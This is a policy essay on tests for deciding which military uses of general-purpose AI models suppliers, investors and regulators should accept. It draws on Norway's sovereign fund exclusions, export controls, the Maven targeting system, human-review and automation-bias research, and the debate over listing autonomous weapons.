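# Drawing Lines Between Acceptable and Unacceptable Military Uses of General-Purpose AI

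## Who draws lines on military work, and by what kinds of test

Companies build general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to do many different tasks. Armed forces buy these models, as do offices and schools, so AI companies have to decide which military contributions they will make. A company may supply a model, access to it, adaptation to a particular job, engineering help or computing power, and regulators have to decide which of these to allow. Investors, ethics councils and export-control offices have faced a similar question about ordinary industrial goods for decades. They have developed tests for sorting acceptable military business from unacceptable, and have a record of hard cases. Some of these tests and cases also apply to AI.

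Suppose an armed force asks an AI company for a model to read its files on several thousand sites and rank them as possible targets, so that commanders look at the most important ones first. An officer will approve each strike. Something close to this has already happened. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Central Command reached the model through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir.

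Knowing that a request is military does little to settle whether a company should accept it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that armed forces may use AI to forecast when weapons will need repair and to organise supply lines. A company that refused all military work would refuse those jobs along with targeting.

Asking whether the product is a weapon is not much more helpful. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A ranking tool is a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) object that the "red lines" of the leading AI companies focus on autonomous weapons and overlook decision support, which is what the companies are helping to build today. They worry about speed. Some Israeli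 soldiers in the Gaza war reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target, and an approval given that fast may add little. Supporters of these tools answer that better intelligence and more precise strikes spare civilians. This is still disputed, and Shoker and Dorsey consider the public evidence for it poor.

### Investors, regulators and suppliers

Investors decide whether to own part of a company. The best-documented case is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil income for future generations. In 2020 it had small stakes in more than 9,000 companies in over 70 countries, according to *Values and Responsibility* (2020), a Norwegian government committee's review of the fund's ethics. An independent Council on Ethics assesses the companies. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the fund and publishes an exclusion list of companies that the fund will not hold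 because of what they make or do. Other investors also use the Council's work. The Norwegian pension company KLP relies on the Council's reading of the term "key component" in its own weapons decisions, according to KLP's *Decision to exclude companies*.

Regulators decide whether a company may make a sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of many dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) requires each state that is party to it to run a national control system for conventional arms and refuse certain transfers.

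AI companies have only recently begun drawing these lines. Their usage policies set out what customers may do with their models, and they negotiate further terms in contracts. Kane and Chaudhry write that in May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies that may supply frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

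Precedents from investment need care, because refusal by an investor differs from refusal by a supplier. An investor that disapproves of a weapon sells its shares in the company that makes it. This ends the investor's own connection with the weapon, but the company can go on making it and selling it to the same army. The Mestad committee described the purpose of the guidelines for Norway's fund as keeping the fund out of companies that contribute to gross violations of ethical norms, and treated any improvement in the companies' behaviour as an additional effect.

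An AI company controls a product in use. It can deny access, alter the model, write conditions into the contract or, in some arrangements, withdraw the service during an operation. It therefore seems to bear more responsibility for the result than a small shareholder does, and its mistakes do more harm. Unlike a sale of shares, a wrong refusal can take a working tool away from people who need it to defend themselves.

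How much control a supplier keeps depends on the contract. In April 2026 Google reportedly signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story relayed by Fudan University. The agreement includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. A regulator's refusal reaches further than an investor's or a supplier's because it binds every exporter in the country, while a customer turned away by one AI company can go to the other seven.

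### Three kinds of test

A product test classifies an item by what it is. American exporters start with this test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), they ask "What is it?", and the answer is the item's place on the Commerce Control List. The Arms Trade Treaty lists eight categories of conventional arms, including battle tanks, warships and small arms. The result of a product test doesn't depend on the buyer, so a company can know it in advance and nobody has to investigate a foreign army. The test works badly for products with no fixed purpose. A language model fits none of the treaty's eight categories, and the same model may rank targets and draft a school's timetable.

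A component test is based on how much a weapon depends on a part. Without such a test, a firm could make the guidance unit of a forbidden missile without breaking the rules, because a guidance unit on its own is not a missile. These tests vary in how far down the supply chain they reach. The treaty covers parts and components only where the export is in a form that "provides the capability to assemble" the listed arms. American control lists go much further and cover raw materials and production equipment. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export agency, warns companies that even software sent by e-mail may need a licence.

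Norway's guidelines cover only "key components". The Council on Ethics explains in *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* that it has had trouble with the word "key", because a nuclear weapon has hundreds of parts that are all necessary and all made for the purpose. Applying a component test to the ranking request means judging whether the force could choose its targets about as well, and as fast, without the model.

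A customer test depends on who will use the product and how, which exporters call the end user and the end use. The American regulations break this into three questions: "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?" This is the laborious test, since someone has to predict another party's behaviour, and the bodies that apply it demand different degrees of certainty. Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty obliges a state to refuse a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Otherwise, Article 7 requires the state to assess the potential for serious violations, consider measures that might reduce the danger, and refuse if an "overriding risk" remains.

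In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds all states to a "clear risk" standard, whether or not they have joined the treaty. Norway's guidelines use the phrase "unacceptable risk". A body that must know a crime is coming will turn away far fewer buyers than one that need only judge the risk unacceptable.

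Norway sorts the tests for excluding companies into two groups. A product-based criterion excludes a company for making certain products or their key components, whoever buys them, while a conduct-based criterion excludes it for what it does or contributes to, including through its customers.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

Product tests for weapons and customer tests both take much of their standard from international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties fight. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may resort to force, so a customer can comply with humanitarian law in a war it had no right to start.

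The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) begins with distinction, the rule that a party may direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building or vehicle is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian train that carries weapons and soldiers may qualify. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC's examples include a soldier who fires in all directions and a ten-tonne bomb used against a single building.

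Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The rule of precautions puts these standards into practice by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, call off an attack that proves unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

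A separate rule protects soldiers by barring any party from using weapons of a kind that causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering in 1996 as harm beyond what legitimate military aims make unavoidable. This idea inspired the ban on blinding lasers. States accept the rule in general but disagree about how to tell when a weapon breaches it.

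A few weapons violate these principles however carefully soldiers use them, and a product test can identify those. Other weapons violate them only when used in certain ways, which a customer test can address but a product test cannot.

International humanitarian law has no explicit rule on AI. The ICRC holds that the law's duties bind people, who must judge for themselves whether each attack is lawful. Commanders may use software to calculate a blast radius or estimate collateral damage, as long as they treat the result as information and make the legal assessment themselves. On this view, a ranking model is lawful in principle. Whether officers who receive 1,000 targets a day still verify each one is a factual question about the particular armed force. Shoker and Dorsey add that technology can raise the standard an attacker has to meet when it makes extra precautions feasible.

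### How Norway's Council on Ethics worked

Norway applied all three tests to real companies for two decades and published its reasons. The fund's ethical guidelines date from 2004 and drew on the report of the earlier Graver Committee. A royal decree of 19 November 2004 established the Council. The Ministry of Finance appoints its five members, who work independently of the ministry. A secretariat, which had eight people in 2020, does the groundwork. The guidelines rest on two obligations that can conflict: to earn a good return for future generations, and to avoid investing in companies that contribute to grossly unethical conditions.

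The weapons criterion in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* barred the fund from holding companies that "develop or produce weapons or key components of weapons" where those weapons "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". A soldier can murder a civilian with a rifle, but the criterion did not exclude rifle makers because that is not a rifle's normal use. The guidelines listed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cluster munitions, antipersonnel mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons that wound with fragments doctors cannot detect.

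Exclusion was compulsory for these products but optional under the conduct-based criteria, which required an unacceptable risk that the company "contributes to or is responsible for" a listed wrong. Two of these wrongs bear directly on military customers. One is "serious violations of the rights of individuals in situations of war or conflict". The other, added in 2021, is the sale of weapons to states at war that use them in serious and systematic breach of the rules on hostilities.

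A case usually began with monitoring. Two outside services searched news reports and databases for companies in the portfolio, while organisations and individuals sent in tips and the Council ran its own surveys of high-risk fields. The secretariat then made a first assessment of how serious the violation was, how closely the company was connected with it and how likely it was to continue. If the Council pursued the case, it wrote to the company early with questions, consulted experts and sometimes hired investigators. *The Council’s working methods* (Council on Ethics, 2025) notes that some companies supplied a lot of information and some never replied. In conduct cases the company also received the draft recommendation and could comment on it. Some firms changed their operations at that stage, and the Council could then monitor them informally or recommend formal observation.

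The Council sent its finished recommendation to Norges Bank, which made the decision. Before excluding a company, the Bank had to consider whether it could do more good by using its influence as a shareholder. If it chose exclusion, it sold the shares, which could take several months, before announcing the decision. The Council published its recommendation at the same time as the announcement, whether or not the Bank had followed it.

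The Council on Ethics says the threshold for exclusion is intentionally high and the guidelines are forward-looking, not meant to punish companies for past acts. Its record from 2015 to 2025 supports the claim of a high threshold. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases and was in contact with about 60 companies a year, and Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its recommendation. The Bank placed 23 under observation, including seven the Council had wanted to exclude, and chose engagement for ten more. It also readmitted 20 companies in the same period.

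The procedure ran in this form until 7 November 2025, when the ministry suspended new exclusions pending a review. In most cases, the Council had difficulty getting reliable information and deciding whether the company was closely enough connected to the violation. In wars, where many companies contribute a little to what an army does, the Council considered how important the company's activity was in making the violation possible, and whether the company supplied goods sporadically or adapted them specially for the conflict. An investigator can learn much less from examining a general-purpose model than from examining a cluster bomb, because the model's part in an attack depends on the data, software and people to which the armed force connects it.

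## Establishing what a general-purpose model does in a military system

A test for acceptable military use can give the wrong answer if it starts from wrong facts, and the facts about military AI are easy to get wrong. When the army asks the model to rank several thousand sites, for example, it might adopt the ranking as its strike list, or it might use the model to search a list that its own analysts have already checked. A newspaper could fairly describe either as using AI for targeting. To tell them apart, a supplier has to know which part of the system it provides, at what point in an attack that part matters, and what people do with the output.

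### The layers and who supplies them

A military AI system usually has several layers, supplied by different organisations. The first is computing power, the chips and data centres on which the rest runs. The second is the base model, a general-purpose model as its developer ships it. Someone may then adapt this model, for example by training it further on military data or relaxing the restrictions that apply to ordinary customers. Integrating software connects the models to the armed force's own data and displays the results. The last layer is the weapon, which may contain no AI.

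The best-documented example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs the system's structure from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

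| Layer | What it does in Maven | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Runs the models on classified networks | Secure data centres; the Pentagon wants more that the government owns and contractors run |
| Base model | Answers questions in plain language, finds patterns in text and detections | Anthropic (Claude), later also xAI (Grok) |
| Adapted or specialised model | Spots objects in satellite and drone images | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, among others |
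| Integrating software | Joins data feeds, models and staff in one interface | Palantir |
| Weapon | Strikes the target | Arms manufacturers |

The base model can in principle be replaced. Palantir claims that its software works with many language models, and a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that the US Marine Corps plans to use Maven without Claude. Replacing a model quickly is harder. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, complained that connecting another one to those networks took a lot of work. By June the government counted three proprietary models that could support critical operations on its Secret and Top Secret networks, Gizmodo reported. The army's ability to manage without Claude therefore changed within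 a few months.

The military role of computing power is easy to overlook because a data centre looks much the same whoever uses it. The Pentagon regards computing power as a bottleneck. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that his department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). When a civil rights group sued xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres, government lawyers argued that shutting off the power would threaten military operations.

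Some users need none of the other layers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. A company that sells access to the public can have military users it has never negotiated with.

### Where a model can enter an attack

American planners divide an attack into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

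Finding means noticing something that might be a target. In Maven, vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each candidate. They are appealing because of the volume of material. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Language models can process text such as reports and social media posts, and can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models.

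Fixing a target means establishing exactly where and what it is. Maven compares sources to do this, and Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. A language model lets an analyst query those sources in ordinary English. Tracking means keeping the target in view as it moves. Sensors and vision models do this, and a language model is less useful for it.

At the target stage, staff decide whether to strike and with what. Maven contains an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for a strike, and staff can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also recommends weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance. Language models can propose courses of action, which brings them close to the decision.

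Engaging means ordering the strike and carrying it out. A Maven user can give the order from the same screen. If software gave the order instead, the system would become an autonomous weapon, which other tests address. Assessing means judging the damage, mostly from images, and the result affects whether the force strikes again.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to need eight or nine systems to get from identifying a target to acting on it, and moved detections between them by hand. The old method was slow, but handling each target several times gave people several chances to notice a mistake.

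In a large campaign, many targets come from plans that staff prepare in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the process, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then write the orders for individual units. A language model could help at any of these steps without processing live video or controlling a weapon.

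An error early in this process can go uncaught to the end. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the building became a target. Defense One concludes that the targeting process moved faster than staff could check it. The outdated record had nothing to do with AI, and planners without Maven might have made the same mistake, but faster software probably left less time to catch it.

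### What the record of actual use supports

The public evidence on speed in the Iran campaign is fairly consistent. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Stanley swore in a court statement that the system enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and later gave a figure of 13,000 in 38 days. Mazol said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Both officials were promoting their own programme, though Stanley gave the first figure under oath. An earlier exercise supports their accounts. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

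Claude's role is much less clear. Kane and Chaudhry credit Claude with generating and prioritising the targets of the first day. According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post reported that Maven as a whole suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on. Maven's image analysis and data fusion are older than any large language model, and Joshi says Claude recommends no targets itself but helps the other modules work together.

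A figure from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, suggests a larger role. GZERO Media (2026) reports from an interview with Manson that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 after. CSIS also mentions a fivefold gain, but takes it from an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two reports may well rest on the same evidence. Processing a target is also different from striking it, and 13,000 strikes in 38 days comes to about 340 a day. The record shows at most that Claude helped staff process and organise far more candidates, and nobody has publicly shown that it chose them.

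Headlines about Grok also went beyond the evidence. In June 2026, news outlets reported that xAI's model had helped direct 2,000 strikes on Iran, based on Stanley's statement in the turbine lawsuit. According to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), Stanley stated that Grok was already in use within Project Maven, that Maven had enabled the 2,000 strikes, and that Grok had greatly increased efficiency. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. CSIS names Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language models in the opening days of the war. The government also filed the statement to protect xAI's electricity supply. The statement is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June but weak evidence that it mattered in the first 96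 hours.

Less is public about Venezuela. American forces reportedly used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro early in 2026. Defence commentators on ChinaTalk's *Anthropic v DoW* could only guess what Claude did. One said that it "could have just been making maps", and another imagined an officer asking it for a list of Spanish-language broadcasters. An administration official said that Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software, and that the question caused alarm in the Pentagon.

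The largest military use of general-purpose AI, by number of users, is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial chatbots to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon says ChatGPT's tasks there are planning, policy, logistics and administration, for example filling in travel forms. More than two million people used the portal in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Official announcements are reliable evidence of what the portal offers, but not of what people type into it.

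Israel's best-known targeting tools, Gospel and Lavender, are systems for generating target recommendations, not commercial chatbots. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had also steeply increased its use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI after October 2023. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after a review found support for parts of the Guardian's reporting on mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft based the review on its own business records and did not read the customer's content. The case is therefore good evidence that a large military used commercial AI heavily, but it provides little evidence of what the models contributed to any particular strike.

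Maven is gaining customers. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). A supplier whose model is part of Maven may have to learn how several armies work, since each has its own procedures for checking a target.

### Whether a person decides

Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relied on this in June 2026 when an interviewer asked about the Minab strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei did not know what part Claude had played, but said its use had not broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. This is probably an accurate description of the procedure, but how much protection it offers depends on how people respond to a machine's advice.

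Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. It may lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice, and it can also be deadly. In 1988, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

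Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After some practice, each cadet did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds the cadet gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

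Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for civilians. Both percentages appear to be out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also responded to the type of adviser roughly as a sensible user would. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them.

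The researchers also counted correct advice as rejected in about 45% of trials in both groups, which is probably too high. The number of trials almost equals the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

The cadets were volunteers who earned a few bonus points, and none was yet a working officer. West Point's training may explain their advantage, but the design can't establish that. Independent judgment was also easier in the experiment than in a targeting cell. Each cadet formed an opinion before seeing the machine's, and in the rounds that counted could check it against a picture, whereas a Maven operator often starts from the machine's candidate. The AI in the experiment was frequently wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more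 errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation. Real operators, who see a system get most things right, may defer to it more than the cadets did.

Research on other professions is somewhat reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. People who care about the result and know the subject seem to check more, but none of these experiments tested whether they still check after the hundredth target of a shift.

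Reports from inside the American military are more worrying. Manson told GZERO Media that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine is presenting or why, and that the military knows its models are prone to sycophancy and hallucination but lacks sufficient fixes. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour. Neither gives a measured error rate. Data on how often officers reject the system's proposals would settle the matter, but it is not public, and the Carnegie Endowment complains that the government will not disclose even basic facts about what its AI systems do.

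The dispute over Lavender suggests that the important human decision sometimes comes before the approval of a target. Reports that Israeli soldiers had only seconds to validate each target shaped much of the debate. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Responsible Statecraft gives the system's false-positive rate as 10%. If that means one flagged person in ten was not a militant, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 mistakes, and an officer who sees only the list can't tell which names are wrong. The commander who accepted that error rate made the most consequential choice. Similarly, if a force's standing procedures require staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures, not with a biased operator.

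A model meant to support decisions is in effect making them when the person reviewing its output has no realistic way to reach a different answer. To reach one, the reviewer needs evidence that the model did not select, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse. A reviewer who has all three will sometimes refuse. An armed force could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the model's recommendations and counting how many they catch. A supplier that relies on a human making the final decision has good reason to ask for the results.

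### Eight questions for the supplier

Before classifying a request, a company needs answers to these questions, in writing and as specific as it can get.

1. Which layers does the company supply, and who supplies the others?
2. Has anyone adapted the model for this customer, by further training, special instructions or looser restrictions, and who did it?
3. At which stage of an attack, if any, does the model's output come in, and is it a summary, a list, a ranking or a recommendation?
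4. What data does the model work from, how old is it, and who checks it?
5. Who reviews the output, with what other evidence, for how long, and how often do they reject it?
6. How has the armed force measured errors on this particular task, and what rate has it accepted?
7. What would the force do without the model, and how long would it take to replace?
8. After delivery, what can the company still see, change or switch off?

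A company can usually answer the first and last questions from its own contracts. It may know how a model was adapted only if it did the work itself, since an integrator or the armed force can also change the model. Classification is most likely to hide the answers to questions 3 to 6, which distinguish a search tool from a system that in effect chooses targets. For Maven, public sources answer the first question well and the third and seventh in part. They answer the fourth only for one building in Minab, because investigators looked into a strike there that went wrong. They contain almost nothing on review times, rejection rates or accepted error rates.

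Company staff with security clearances may learn more, but they cannot publish it, so outsiders have to take the company's word. Asking about each operation may also fail. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026), a senior administration official said the Pentagon could not work with a company that wanted to negotiate individual uses. Questions about procedure are harder to refuse on grounds of secrecy, because an armed force can describe how its reviewers check a candidate target, and how it tests those reviewers, without naming any target.

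## Choosing the weapons and uses to forbid outright

Some requests can be refused without asking those eight questions. If an army wants help making nerve gas, it doesn't matter who reviews the model's output or how old the data is. A list of forbidden weapons and uses settles such cases quickly and lets customers know in advance what they cannot have. But it leaves little room for judgment afterwards, so each entry needs a reason that holds for every customer.

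### Three grounds for an entry

The simplest ground for forbidding a use outright is that a treaty bans the weapon. States have already argued over the wording, and a company that refuses can point to a rule it did not invent. But treaties tend to arrive late, some ban the use of a weapon without banning its manufacture, and states can leave them. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, because they wanted the option of mining their borders against Russia.

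A list can also be based on what a weapon does when soldiers use it as intended. Norway's "normal use" criterion works this way and doesn't depend on a treaty. *The weapon criterion and the development of autonomous weapons* (Council on Ethics, 2015) noted that the eight weapon types on the list of Norway's sovereign wealth fund had not changed since 2004. The list included cluster munitions, and the first companies Norway decided to exclude were eight of their makers, according to *No skal Noreg tene pengar på dommedagsvåpen* (Nyhus, 2026). States didn't adopt the cluster munitions treaty until 2008, so an investor that had waited for it would have held those shares for several more years.

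The third ground is broad public rejection, which explains why the fund excludes tobacco even though it isn't a weapon and no treaty bans it. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021), the government applied this ground when it proposed excluding producers of recreational cannabis, which is illegal in Norway. It declined to exclude alcohol producers, gaming companies or arms makers in general because Norwegian society had no broad consensus against them. This ground is harder for an AI company to use because it sells in many countries whose publics disagree about war, while Norway's fund belongs to one public with one parliament.

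In practice Norway combines the three. The Mestad committee, whose 2020 summary the Norwegian government published in English, wanted the guidelines to rest on norms with broad support. It treated international conventions as good evidence of that support, but said a direct link to a convention doesn't suit every criterion. New entries go through a political process in which an expert committee proposes them, the public comments, the government writes a white paper and parliament debates it.

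### What supports each of Norway's eight entries

| Weapon | What treaties ban | Main ground for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiling (1972); use in war (1925) | Treaty |
| Chemical weapons | Development, production, stockpiling and use (1993) | Treaty |
| Antipersonnel mines | Development, production, stockpiling and use (1997) | Treaty |
| Cluster munitions | Development, production, stockpiling and use (2008) | Normal use from 2004, then also treaty |
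| Weapons that wound with undetectable fragments | Use (1980) | Normal use, with treaty support |
| Blinding lasers | Use and transfer (1995) | Normal use, with treaty support |
| Incendiary weapons | Certain uses, mainly against or near civilians (1980) | Normal use |
| Nuclear weapons | Everything, but only for parties to the 2017 ban treaty, which Norway has not joined | Normal use and public rejection |

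Treaties forbid anyone in a member state to make the first four weapons. The next three fall under protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add rules on particular weapons. These protocols restrict what armies may do, so a factory can often make the weapons without breaching the protocols. Norway's criterion therefore goes further than the law on these three.

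Of the three weapons, incendiary weapons have the weakest treaty basis for exclusion. The protocol protects civilians from flame weapons but allows their use against troops in open country. Excluding every maker of incendiary weapons means judging that burning people is cruel enough to violate humanitarian principles even when they are lawful targets. Many people would agree, but states have declined to write that moral judgment into law.

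Nuclear weapons have no general treaty ban either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), bars its other members from acquiring the weapons, and obliges all members to pursue disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but the judges could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The present Norwegian dispute concerns this unresolved question.

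The CCW protocols define weapons by their design or primary effect. The ban on undetectable fragments covers weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with such fragments. The laser protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, so it does not cover a range-finding laser that injures an eye by accident. An incendiary weapon is one "primarily designed" to set fires or cause burns. A general-purpose model has no such primary effect and is not designed for one specific weapon. A list based on design purpose can catch a version adapted for a banned weapon but will miss the ordinary model, so an AI company's list has to name uses.

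### The European Union's shorter list

The European Union relies almost entirely on treaties. Its 2022 sustainable-finance disclosure rules require fund managers to report their exposure to "controversial weapons", defined as antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Its 2020 rules on which companies climate benchmarks must exclude used the same phrase but defined it through treaties, United Nations principles and national laws. Fund managers could not be sure whether that definition included nuclear weapons, and some avoided defence companies altogether.

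In June 2025 the European Commission published a package to ease investment in defence. The Commission replaced "controversial weapons" with "prohibited weapons" in the benchmark rules and limited the term to the same four types, reasoning that most member states belong to conventions that expressly ban them. It used the same narrow category in November 2025, when it proposed rewriting the disclosure regulation.

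The European definition is easy to apply. Fund managers in Madrid and Helsinki will get the same answer without having to judge whether a weapon is cruel. But the list adds almost nothing to the law. It omits half of Norway's entries, including nuclear weapons, and an autonomous weapon could be added only after a treaty had banned it. The list could also shrink. After the five departures, 22 of the 27 member states remain in the mine convention. If nine more left, most member states would be outside it, and the stated reason for listing mines would no longer apply.

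### The proposal to list autonomous weapons

The Council on Ethics said as early as its 2015 annual report that it would begin monitoring companies that might be developing fully autonomous weapons, and would consider whether investing in those companies was compatible with the guidelines.

Five years later the Mestad committee proposed adding "lethal autonomous weapons" as a ninth type. The committee reasoned that beyond a certain degree of automation, people hand the machine both the physical act of killing and the decision to use force, including when, against whom and how. It found this "fundamentally problematic" without meaningful human control.

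The committee accepted that machines might become better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians, but said the objection would remain because accountability under humanitarian law would still erode. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. If a machine picks a target that its commander could not have foreseen and kills a family, the commander may have intended nothing unlawful and the programmer may have been careful. The law would have been broken with nobody to hold responsible, since a machine cannot be punished.

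There are reasonable objections to this. The state that launched the weapon still owes reparations, and a commander who activates a machine without understanding it may be guilty of recklessness. Soldiers also fire long-range missiles at places they cannot see, and sometimes hit people they never knew were there. A committed defender of autonomous weapons would add that a family cares more about surviving than about how clearly someone could be held accountable for their deaths.

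I think the last point is the hardest for the committee, because the committee's argument gives no reason to expect more deaths. The argument is better read as a claim about incentives, namely that commanders take more care when they know they will answer for a strike, and that a force that loses this pressure may become careless in ways that testing the machine's accuracy would not reveal.

The proposal also stretched the criterion. The other eight weapons on Norway's list are objectionable because of their physical effects, which are the same whoever fires them. An autonomous drone may carry an ordinary explosive charge, and the committee objected to how the decision to fire was made, which a list based on effects had never covered.

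### The government's refusal, and whether its reasons still hold

In April 2021 the government declined. It agreed that autonomous weapons raised fundamental problems, but chose to wait because the weapons had no clear definition and, according to the committee, nobody had yet used them. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance promised to keep examining the idea in view of international talks.

The government had a point about definition in 2021, because the committee's proposed guideline text added "lethal autonomous weapons" to the list without defining the term. That objection is weaker now, because the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets on their own, including systems that an operator can override. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, are in a separate category.

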